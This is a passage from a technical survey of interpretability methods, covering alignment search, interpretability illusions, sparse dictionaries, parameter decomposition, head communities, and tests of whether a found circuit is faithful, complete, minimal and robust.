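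Limiting the search to small sets of features makes only some questions easier. If the features are binary and only a few may change, the analyst can try every small set to see whether changing it reverses the forest's prediction, but the exponent in the running time still grows with the size of the set, even in forests of very small trees. For sets whose values guarantee the prediction, the limit doesn't help in general, because checking a single proposed set is already hard.

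*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) makes that check easier by using a stricter condition, that the features settle the vote of each tree in some fixed majority. A simple deletion procedure finds such a set quickly, since checking each tree on its own is easy, but the set may contain features that aren't needed to settle the forest's answer. In the paper's example, a forest of three trees recognises a type of orchid, and two features settle the answer for one flower. When those two features are fixed, tree 2 always votes "yes", and either tree 1 or tree 3 does too, depending on the flower's other features. But the two features don't settle the votes of any fixed pair of trees, so the easier method needs three features.

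In experiments on 15 datasets, the easier method usually found slightly smaller sets than a standard search for features that determine the forest's answer. The comparison somewhat favored the easier method, because Audemard and colleagues kept its smallest result from 50 random deletion orders. Finding the smallest possible set was much harder. With a limit of ten minutes per prediction, they succeeded for only ten predictions, all from one dataset.

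These hardness results are about inputs, but a construction in the same paper leads to a similar result for whole trees. It uses *satisfiability*, a well-known NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition looks like "A or not B or C". For p conditions, we can build a forest with one small tree for each condition, one tree that always votes "yes" and p trees that always vote "no". The forest outputs "yes" by p + 1 votes to p if all the conditions hold, and "no" otherwise. Changing the always-"yes" tree to "no" therefore changes the output on some input exactly when the conditions can all be satisfied.

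So it can be NP-hard to decide whether even one given tree affects the forest's prediction on any input. This is easy to decide for a sample of real inputs, because the analyst can count the votes on each input and check whether the tree is part of a majority that wins by one vote.

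## Changing what counts as one factor: directions, features and groups across layers

The searches so far look for a good set among the given parts of a model, usually neurons, heads or trees. Sometimes no good set exists because the parts are badly chosen. A network may store a concept as a pattern across many neurons that also help to store other concepts, or compute it in one layer and again in a later one. Choosing better parts shrinks the search and can turn such a concept into a single factor.

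### One direction instead of a set of neurons

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network of two neurons. Its inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, and it answers "yes" (a score above zero) only when both are 1:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

score = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

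Suppose an analyst wants to change p inside the network without changing q. The base input, p = 0 and q = 1, has a score of −1.20. The analyst copies activations from a source input with p = 1. Since q should stay at 1, the answer should become "yes" whatever q is in the source.

| What the analyst copies | Source p = 1, q = 1 | Source p = 1, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −0.26, no | 0.08, yes |
| h₂ | −0.86, no | −1.80, no |
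| h₁ and h₂ | 0.08, yes | −0.52, no |
| the direction y₁ | 0.08, yes | 0.08, yes |

None of the three sets of neurons passes both tests. The last row uses the combination y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which equals p on every input. To copy it, the analyst moves the base activations along the direction (0.94, 0.34):

new activations = base activations + (y₁ in source − y₁ in base) × (0.94, 0.34)

The result is (0.60, 1.28), which is what the network computes when p and q are both 1. The component along the direction perpendicular to this one equals q. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees therefore separates the two factors, which the individual neurons mix.

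The yes-or-no tests don't determine the direction exactly, because any direction between about 14 and 23 degrees from the h₁ axis gives the right answer for all 16 combinations of base and source. Two dimensions are easy to search by trial and error, but the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768. A random direction there has about one chance in 10⁴⁹ of lying within 60 degrees of the right one, so the analyst needs some way to learn the right direction.

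### Distributed alignment search

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), matching a proposed explanation to a network often means testing many possible mappings between the two. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, uses gradient descent instead:

1. Write a simple program for the task, with an intermediate variable that the network may also compute.
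2. Choose a layer and the number of directions to use. Together these directions form a *subspace*.
3. Run the network on a base input, but copy the values in the subspace from a source input.
4. Compare the network's answer with the program's answer when its variable takes the source value. Adjust the directions to bring the two closer, leaving the network's weights alone.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between the two answers, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the program's answer. The usual score afterwards is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of such swaps on which the answers agree. Several variables can each have their own subspace, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes a leftover subspace for activity that does not affect the behavior.

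Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural program first checks each pair and then compares the results. In the first layer of a network 16 neurons wide, DAS found subspaces for the two checks with an accuracy of 1.00. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and the set of neurons closest to a learned solution reached 0.73. Guessing would give 0.50. These are the best of three runs, measured on the training data. The search left out most possible sets of neurons, so 0.60 isn't the upper limit for such sets, but the gap between it and the DAS result is large.

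The analyst still has to choose the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studies the language model Alpaca, replaces this choice with a learned mask, so no separate search over sizes is needed. The mask gives each rotated coordinate a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it comes from the source.

A successful subspace may still contain more than one factor. In BERT, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal", but a second rotation split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. In the matching-pairs network, the subspace for the first pair held the result of the comparison, and a second rotation couldn't recover the first object from it.

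DAS works at one place in the network at a time. If several layers carry a concept, the analyst can learn a subspace in each and copy them all in the same run, which makes them one factor by definition. The basic training objective does not identify which layers belong together.

### When a part does more than the whole

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how a direction can change the output as intended even if the model never uses it that way. Suppose a component has two coordinates, u and w, and only w affects later layers. The values of (u, w) are (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The component carries information about the prompt only in u, so copying the whole component from A to B doesn't change the output.

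Suppose we copy only the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. Its values on the two prompts differ by √2, so the intervention adds (1, 1) to B's activations and produces (0, 1). This sets the coordinate w to 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and changes the output. Gradient descent will readily find the diagonal, which combines a direction that varies between the prompts but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but is normally inactive.

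MLPs provide many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 directions in each MLP have no effect on later layers. In the Mary-and-John task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS on an MLP that contributes almost nothing to the behavior and found a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions.

Another possible interpretation is that the direction is real and a second direction normally cancels its effect. In the example, copying the opposite diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes w by −1, so the two effects sum to zero. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but they find it implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of the model would have to contain such a pair. Other researchers dispute their interpretation. The disagreement matters less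 for joint influence, because on either view the two directions have no effect together, and reporting only one of them is misleading.

Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method. In the same task, they found a direction that did carry the position information, and confirmed this with experiments on how the model uses that direction. They also argue that searching the residual stream is less likely to produce the illusion than searching inside an MLP.

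Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) identify a more general cause of inflated effects in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that when an analyst splits a state into directions at right angles, the effects of copying each part separately add up to the effect of copying the whole state, as long as the response is roughly linear. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state moves the output in the opposite direction.

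The two-neuron network shows this exactly. With the source p = 1, q = 1, copying both neurons raises the score by 1.28. Copying a direction at 32.5 degrees raises it by 1.35, and copying the direction at right angles to that lowers it by 0.07. Training that rewards the largest possible increase on this pair would prefer 32.5 degrees to the correct 20. (The 32.5-degree direction fails with the other source, so varied training pairs help.)

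In real models the excess is much larger. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a single direction to reverse Qwen2.5-0.5B's judgment of film reviews, using the last state before the output. It moved the answer 3.0 times as far as copying the whole state did, and across six small models the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the whole-state effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. This held across fourteen models, which is strong evidence that the objective caused the excess. Copying the whole state at the same place requires no training, so it is an easy reference for any learned part. It would also expose the dormant direction in the example above.

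### Maps that can fit almost any explanation

Rotations are a narrow class of mappings. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens if any reversible mapping from activations to variables is allowed. It proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any program for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some setting that produces each possible answer. Roughly, the mapping can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, computes the program's variable, and after a swap chooses activations that lead to the required answer.

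The theorem shows only that a perfect mapping exists, but experiments suggest that one can also be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings for the Mary-and-John task on Pythia language models with random weights. These models can't do the task at all, yet the mappings reached 100 percent accuracy on held-out examples. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear mapping came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

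The obvious reply is to allow only linear mappings, as standard DAS does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this restriction on the grounds that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable in a non-linear form. But researchers have found such cases in small recurrent networks, and Sutter and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models also encode some concepts non-linearly. A linear search would miss these. The restriction may also affect where a variable seems to be. In the matching-pairs network, flexible mappings recover the two checks in the deeper layers, but linear ones do not.

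The complexity of the mapping needed is still informative. As Pythia trained, simpler and simpler mappings were enough, so the model itself was evidently performing more of the computation. Even linear searches need this kind of check. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks and found that accuracy was no better than chance in small ones, but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

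### Features that span several layers

DAS needs a hypothesis about what the network computes. A *sparse dictionary* doesn't. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with most of the f's equal to zero

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. The earliest dictionaries of this kind, sparse autoencoders, usually covered one layer. If a concept persists through six layers, it will appear in six separate dictionaries, and the analyst must again search for a set of features.

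A *crosscoder*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, reads several layers together and reconstructs all of them from one list. Each feature has a single activation but a separate direction in every layer. Training minimises

sum over layers of the squared reconstruction error + λ × sum over features of (fᵢ × total length of its directions)

where λ is the price of using features. Suppose two layers carry the same signal and act as an OR gate. If the crosscoder has learned the signal as one feature, subtracting that feature from both layers removes the answer in a single test.

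A *cross-layer transcoder* is trained to predict the outputs of the network's MLPs accurately while keeping few features active. Each feature reads the residual stream in one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If several MLPs in a row amplify the same signal, one feature can represent the whole chain.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used these features to build *attribution graphs*, which show how features affect one another on a given prompt. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give the strength of a link as

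link = (direction the first feature writes) × J × (direction the second feature reads)

J describes how a small change at the first place affects the second. The analyst computes it with all the non-linear steps, including the attention patterns, frozen at their values on that prompt. Everything between the two features is then linear, so the effects of several features on the input to another add up, and the analyst doesn't need to test them in sets.

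The receiving feature itself isn't linear, though. If its value is max(0, input − 1) and two earlier features each contribute 1 to its input, it behaves like the earlier AND gate. The links add up to 2, but the joint effect is only 1.

Freezing attention also leaves out why information moved between tokens. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and examined the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Features for "large" link directly to the answer "small", but the signal has to move between tokens, and accounting for 80 percent of the link took more than forty attention heads. A feature graph that looks simple can therefore stand for many heads.

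Critics often object that dictionaries leave something out. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* gives this as one reason to analyse a model's own heads and neurons, which involve no reconstruction error. The usual remedy is to add the missing part back as an error term, so that the output is correct and the graph shows how much influence passes through the error terms. Draye and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of the influence in the graph passes through features, a measure called the replacement score. This is a fairly good approximation, but a backup could still lie in the remainder, and nobody can interpret an error term as a concept.

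### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. The two-neuron network has four weights between its inputs and its neurons, and we can split them into two components:

(weights from p) + (weights from q) = (0.94, 0.34) for p + (−0.34, 0.94) for q

Each component affects both neurons. When q = 0, the second component contributes nothing, so deleting it leaves the score unchanged. Deleting a neuron, by contrast, disturbs the processing of both inputs. The split gives the same two factors as the rotation did, but it doesn't require a base, a source or a hypothesis about p.

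In a real network the analyst doesn't know the components in advance. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, who proposed the approach in early 2025, learn them with an objective that requires the components to add up to the original weights, a few of them to be enough to reproduce the output on any one input, and each to be simple. A component can include weights from any number of layers, so a computation that spans layers can be one factor. To intervene on a component, the analyst subtracts it from the weights.

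The experiments used toy networks whose correct components were known. One network compressed five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them, and the method found one component for each feature. Another spread its computation over two layers of 25 neurons each, and the learned components spanned both layers.

The original method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. A successor from the same year, *stochastic parameter decomposition*, handles somewhat larger models. For each input, it estimates which components matter and then weakens random mixtures of the others, requiring the output to stay the same. This training tests components in sets, which is useful when some are backups for others. If two components can each produce the answer, the method can't label both as unnecessary, because weakening both would change the output. But like a learned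 mask, it can label one of them as unnecessary, so it may not list every backup.

Many sets of components add up to the same weights, and the only basis for choosing among them is a preference for few and simple components. Recovering the known components of toy networks is good evidence that this preference can work, but a large language model has no known correct components to check against.

### Groups of heads

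A simpler way to get larger factors is to group existing parts. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* does this using the weights alone. If W describes what one part writes to the residual stream and R what a later part reads, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1, and for randomly oriented parts C² averages 1/d in a stream of d dimensions. Each pair of heads in GPT-2 small has three possible channels, because a head can use what it reads in three ways. Of the resulting 28,512 channels, 1,051 were unusually strong compared with others of the same kind at the same distance. A standard clustering algorithm then divided 133 of the 144 heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. Five communities have only 32 subsets, compared with about 10⁴⁰ for 133 heads.

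One community of 30 heads contained all five of the strongest induction heads. The test of its influence used 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model predicts the copy much better than the original, and the difference is the induction gain. The table shows the percentage of this gain that disappeared when each set of heads was fixed at its average output. The controls are random sets of the same size, either with the same number of heads in each layer as the community or drawn only from outside it.

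| Model | Community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Layer-matched control | Outside control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 heads | 60.8 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

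(Values above 100 mean that the model predicted the copy worse than the original.)

The results for GPT-2 small and medium are convincing, since removing the community eliminates nearly all the gain and removing random sets eliminates almost none. In GPT-2 medium, testing only the five best-known heads would have shown an effect of less than 5 percent. Removing heads as a group also captures interactions among them. In GPT-2 small, removing one head that passes on information about the previous token reduced the gain by 1.9 percent, and removing 24 other members reduced it by 13.5 percent. Removing all 25 together reduced it by 72.9 percent.

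The larger the group, the harder it is to find a fair control. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so no separate set can have the same number in each layer. The layer-matched control therefore had to include 222 members of the community, and it destroyed almost as much of the gain. A control of 443 heads from outside the community destroyed only 2.9 percent. This shows that size alone doesn't explain the result, but the outside control has a different distribution over layers, so it can't rule out that the layers matter more than the grouping. The evidence from GPT-Neo is weaker still, because random heads destroyed most of the gain, and the paper treats that model as a caveat instead of as support.

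The same paper also combines the couplings of all heads to find two directions in the residual stream that matter for induction. Deleting these directions at every layer removed 82 to 96 percent of the gain in six models, while deleting random pairs of directions removed at most 3 percent. Deleting the two directions also damaged the prediction of ordinary text much more than removing the community did. In GPT-2 small, it raised the loss by 1.6 instead of 0.5. The pair of directions is therefore a less specific factor than the community, even though it covers only two of 768 dimensions and the community contains 30 of 144 heads.

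### Training a model to use fewer connections

Another option is to change the model until its existing parts are easier to analyse. An ordinary attention head gives every earlier token at least a little weight, so it has a large number of weak connections. Draye and colleagues add a gate to each connection and continue training the model to

minimise the expected number of open gates, while keeping the prediction loss at or below a target

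The pressure to close gates increases while the model meets the target loss and decreases when it doesn't. GPT-2 started with a loss of 3.48 and kept only 0.22 percent of its attention connections at a target of 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger language model, started at 2.25 and kept 0.44 percent at a target of 2.29.

Draye and colleagues then ranked the heads by their separate effects and kept enough of them to preserve 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task that involved copying a sequence of letters, this took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse one. An analyst could test all 512 subsets of 9 heads, but not the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ subsets of 61. Across the tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The link from "large" to "small" went from more than forty heads to five.

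Because the training changes the weights, these circuits describe the new model. The sparse OLMo is a reasonable replacement for the original because it largely keeps the original's performance on standard benchmarks, but two models can perform equally well for different reasons. Training may have removed the backups that made the original hard to analyse, so studying those backups requires the original. The ranking, which misses redundancy, may also have selected heads poorly in the original, so some of the 61 heads may not have been needed.

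### What is left to search

Redefining the factors means choosing among many directions, dictionaries or groupings instead of among many sets of neurons. Gradient descent makes this choice practical, but the result depends on the objective, as with the inflated directions, and on settings such as the number of features. For example, a larger dictionary may split one feature into several, so that what the smaller dictionary treated as a single factor is again a set.

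Features can interact too. The GPT-2 transcoders had about 24,600 features per layer, 32 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream, which makes some 300 million pairs within each layer. Only a small fraction of features are active on any one prompt, so an analyst can apply the earlier search methods to those. But a backup feature may be inactive until the main one is removed, in which case an attribution graph of the original run omits it. The analyst can look for such features with the same kind of conditional test used for backup heads, by removing the main features and running the model again.

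## Testing whether a found set is the right one

A search usually returns a set of parts even when it hasn't found what the analyst was looking for, so the set needs to be tested separately. The tests check whether the set reproduces the behavior, whether it leaves out relevant parts, whether it includes unnecessary ones, whether a random set would do as well, and whether the result holds on new inputs.

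### Faithfulness

The first test of a circuit is to corrupt everything outside it and compare its output with the full model's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* measures the share of inputs on which the two give different answers. For scores, the analyst can use the faithfulness ratio from the benchmark comparison, where 1 means a perfect match. A ratio well below 1 is a clear failure, but averaging can hide other failures. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 on half the inputs and 1.5 on the other half is wrong on every input, yet its average is exactly 1.

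The test can also be too lenient. In one run by Hadad and colleagues, the search removed every neuron because the output of the empty circuit stayed within the tolerance. They excluded that run from their results. An analyst can guard against this by testing the empty circuit first. If it passes, the tolerance is too wide or the chosen inputs don't engage the behavior.

### Completeness

A faithful circuit may still lack backups, since it works without them. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose score we can write as

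score = (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄)

Each part is 1 normally and 0 when corrupted, so the full model scores 2.

| Proposed circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Score of the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |
| all four parts | 2 | 0 |

The first circuit is faithful, but removing it leaves half the score because A₄ substitutes for A₃. Removing the second circuit eliminates the score, but that circuit can't produce the full score by itself because A₂ is missing. Chen and colleagues prove that, in networks built from such gates, the smallest faithful circuit needs only one edge of each OR gate, and the smallest complete circuit needs only one edge of each AND gate. A circuit must be both faithful and complete before an analyst can expect it to contain every part.

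The last column of the table shows the completeness test that takes less computation of the two in use. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced a stricter one in their work on GPT-2's name circuit. The analyst removes the same group of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the full model, then checks that the two still agree. They should agree for every such group. With the circuit A₁, A₂, A₃, removing A₃ lowers the circuit's score to 1 but leaves the model's at 2, which shows that A₃ has a backup outside the circuit.

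The stricter test takes a lot of computation. A circuit of 26 heads contains about 67 million groups, and Chen and colleagues cite concerns that a small sample of them gives unreliable results. They use the removal test instead. But a set can pass that test for the wrong reason, such as containing an early part that every task needs. Measuring performance on an unrelated task after the removal and using the random controls described below both help detect this.

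### Four grades of minimality

A circuit may also contain parts that contribute nothing. Whether a part is unnecessary depends on the property the analyst wants to keep. In the example above, A₄ is unnecessary if the circuit only has to be faithful, but not if removing the circuit must also eliminate the score.

Even with the property fixed, "minimal" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades and illustrate them with a network of six parts:

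output = v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆

The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the parts are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₆ = 0. The output is the XOR of all six parts, which is x₂ because equal terms cancel. Removing a part sets it to 0. A circuit is the subset of parts that remain, and it is faithful if it outputs x₂ for every input. Of the 64 possible subsets, 16 are faithful.

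| Grade | Requirement | Example | Faithful circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ | 1 |

The circuit v₁ to v₅ is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ leaves an output of 0. It is also locally minimal, because removing v₂ or v₃ changes the output to x₁ ⊕ x₂, and removing v₄ or v₅ changes it to x₁. Hadad and colleagues present it as only quasi-minimal, the weakest grade, which appears to be a slip. The full network is a better example of that grade, since removing v₆ has no effect.

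The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is locally minimal for the same reason: removing any one part changes the output. But v₂ and v₃ cancel, so removing both leaves v₁, which is enough by itself. The circuit v₂, v₄ is subset-minimal, because the two parts together give x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂, while v₂ alone gives x₁ and v₄ alone gives x₁ ⊕ x₂. It still has one more part than the smallest circuit, v₁.

### What the searches guarantee

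The weaker grades take far fewer tests to reach.

| Search | Tests for n parts | Tests for 96 parts | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | 7 | Quasi-minimal |
| One pass of deletion | n | 96 | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit on the way |
| Repeated passes until nothing more can go | up to n(n + 1)/2 | 4,656 | Locally minimal |

When faithfulness is monotone, one pass of deletion is enough for a subset-minimal circuit, for the reason given earlier. Without monotonicity, even repeated passes can end badly. Hadad and colleagues construct a network with the output

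output = max(0, x) − max(0, x) + x

for x between 0 and 1. Treat the three terms as parts. Removing any one of them changes the output to 0 or 2x, so deletion keeps all three. But the first two always cancel, and the last is enough alone. If we add 49 more cancelling pairs, deletion keeps 101 parts where one would do. The network is artificial, but parts that oppose each other are common in real models, as the work on self-repair showed.

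To reach the strongest grade, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets. A circuit that leaves out every member of a blocking set is unfaithful. Under monotonicity, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest collection with a member in every blocking set, and the smallest blocking set is the smallest collection with a member in every faithful circuit. If two heads are interchangeable, each is a faithful circuit on its own, so a blocking set has to contain both. If both heads are needed, the only faithful circuit contains both, and either one is a blocking set. This duality connects the two kinds of set that analysts look for, the parts that preserve a behavior and the parts whose replacement destroys it.

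Hadad and colleagues' algorithm removes each part of the full model on its own, then every pair, then every triple, and records the removals that break the model. After each round, a solver finds the smallest collection that includes at least one member of every recorded group. If this collection is a faithful circuit, it is the smallest one; otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the smallest circuit's size. A digit classifier with 34 neurons has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons, and testing each one requires a formal proof. The tests are independent, so the researchers ran them on 14 processors at once.

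The bound fails without monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full model, so the algorithm would return all five as the smallest circuit, although v₁ alone is enough.

### Random sets as controls

A set of 30 heads may pass the removal test because removing any 30 heads ruins the model. Comparing the set with random sets of the same size can reveal this. The random sets should also match the found set's number of heads in each layer, as in the tests of head communities, because damage to some layers may affect the output more than damage to others. If removing the random sets does as much damage as removing the found one, the test provides little evidence about which heads matter.

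*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) makes this comparison a formal test. The analyst starts from a null hypothesis, a claim the data may give reason to reject. In the paper's example, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is less faithful than 90 percent of random circuits. If this is true, each random circuit has a 90 percent chance of being more faithful than the circuit being tested, so the number of more faithful ones follows a binomial distribution.

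That hypothesis is easy to reject, because if it were true, the circuit would have only a 1 percent chance of beating both of two random circuits. But rejecting it shows only that the circuit is better than more than 10 percent of random circuits. The paper lets users set a hypothesis that is harder to reject, such as that the circuit beats at most 90 percent of random circuits. Rejecting this at the usual 5 percent level takes 29 wins without a loss, or 45 wins out of 46. Showing that the circuit beats more than 99 percent of random circuits takes 299 wins in a row.

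Random sets are often weak baselines, however. If ten of a model's 96 heads matter, a random set of ten will contain about one of them on average. Beating such sets is good evidence that the search found something, but not that it found the best set. Gong and colleagues also compared against the next-strongest heads of the same type, which are harder to beat. Another option is to swap one member of the found set for a factor outside it. If the result stays the same, there is no good reason to single out the original member.

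The search may also need a control, such as running it on a model with random weights. If it succeeds there too, as the flexible mappings of Sutter and colleagues did, its success on the trained model is little evidence that the set it found is the right one.

### Fresh inputs

A search picks the set that did best on its data, and part of that success may be luck. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 sets on 100 inputs each, and every set really changes the output 10 percent of the time. If the chance errors differ from set to set, the best set will appear to change the output about 20 percent of the time. On fresh inputs, that figure will fall to about 10 percent. A large drop like this is the usual sign that the search overfitted its data.

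Datta and colleagues (2017) split the data into training and validation parts. An analyst who uses the validation part to search for sets should hold back a third part to confirm the result. Testing the set on a different kind of input, such as sentences with another structure, can also help. A failure there doesn't refute the original finding, but it limits what the finding covers.

Hadad and colleagues tried the strictest version of this test on image models. For each circuit, they took three images and looked for parts of the model they could delete while keeping the circuit's output close to the full model's. A first search checked the outputs only on those images. A second used verification software to prove that the outputs stayed close for every image in a small region around them. They then used the software to check whether the circuits from the first search also stayed close to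 the full model throughout that region.

| Task | Parts in the model | Average size, images only | Average size, certified | Image-only circuits that held over the region | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
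| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits held every time, as certification guarantees, and had only 0.7 to 3.3 more parts on average than those from the image-only search. The image-only search took less than a third of a second, but most of its circuits failed. On the digits, it mostly found neurons that belonged to the certified circuit, but it missed about four others and included fewer than one that didn't belong.

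These failure rates come from a severe test, because a circuit fails if there is even one bad image anywhere in the region. The rates also depend on the settings. When Hadad and colleagues halved the allowed change to each pixel on the digits, 46 percent of the image-only circuits held. When they made it five times larger, none held, and the certified circuits grew to 29 of the 34 neurons. The share that held rose from 19 to 73 percent when they required only that the correct digit keep at least half its lead over the runner-up. The regions and tolerances also differ between tasks, so the table doesn't show that TaxiNet's circuits are the most fragile.

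Hadad and colleagues also ran the earlier test on the other three tasks, varying the values of the removed parts instead of the images. Between 38 and 63 percent of the ordinary circuits held. Circuits found by replacing parts with their averages did not consistently hold more often than circuits found by zeroing, and on CIFAR-10 they held less often, at 33 percent.

Verification of this kind is not yet practical for the largest models. For a language model, an analyst can only sample more inputs, which can reveal failures but can't prove there are none.

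### How many samples are enough

An analyst can estimate influence, as Datta and colleagues define it, from random pairs of inputs. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of pairs that keeps the error within α, except with probability β:

n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2α²)

For α = β = 0.05, this is ln(40) / 0.005, or 738 pairs. The number doesn't depend on the size of the model or the set.

Datta and colleagues give the same formula, but their wording appears to swap the two symbols, making β the error and α the failure probability. This makes no difference when both are 0.05. But if an analyst wants an error of at most 0.01 with a 5 percent chance of failure, the correct number is 18,445 pairs. The formula as worded gives 1,060, which guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.04 with the same chance of failure.

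The formula covers one set that the analyst chose before looking at the data. To cover M sets at once, we need the chance that any of the M estimates is wrong to stay below β. That chance is at most M times the chance for a single set, so it is enough to divide β by M:

n ≥ ln(2M/β) / (2α²)

The table uses α = β = 0.05 and a model with 96 heads.

| Sets covered | Pairs of inputs needed | Runs needed to measure every set |
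|---|---|---|
| One set | 738 | 738 |
| All 4,560 pairs of heads | 2,423 | 11 million |
| All 2⁹⁶ subsets | 14,047 | 1.1 × 10³³ |

Each extra head adds only about 139 pairs of inputs to the last row, but it doubles the number of sets to measure. A shortage of data therefore rarely prevents an exhaustive search. Many datasets contain 14,000 examples, while 10³³ runs at 100 per second would take more than 10²³ years.

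The guarantee for all subsets covers whichever set a search picks, however it picks it, as long as the analyst estimates that set's influence on the full sample. This makes the guarantee useful even though nobody can measure every subset. An analyst who fixes the final set before drawing new inputs needs less data, and 738 pairs are enough even if the search considered millions of sets.

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to bounded quantities, so it works for influence and accuracy, which lie between 0 and 1, but not directly for KL divergence, which has no upper limit. The sample also has to come from the population the claim is about. An analyst who draws 738 pairs from a single sentence template learns about that template, not about English in general.

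### Several different sets can pass

Several different sets can pass all these tests. Suppose five of a model's 96 heads each cast a vote, the majority determines the answer, and the other heads do nothing. Normally all five vote "yes", and a corrupted head votes "no". Any three of the five form a faithful circuit, and removing those three reverses the answer. No smaller set does either of these things, and only one in 14,288 randomly chosen sets of three does both. So ten different sets pass the faithfulness and removal tests, reach the strongest grade of minimality and easily beat random controls, on fresh inputs as well.

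The stricter completeness test does detect them. After the analyst removes one of the three heads, the circuit outputs "no" while the full model still outputs "yes". Only a set with all five voters passes, but that set isn't a minimal faithful circuit.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows how common such alternatives are in small trained networks. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes the XOR of two inputs. Testing every possible circuit in it turned up 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. For each of these circuits, the paper counted the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates (AND, OR and so on) that were consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8.

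The paper also reports the reverse search, which starts from an algorithm and looks for places where the network might carry it out. Two candidate algorithms for XOR gave 159 different matches, each with a perfect score when the analyst swapped values between inputs. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

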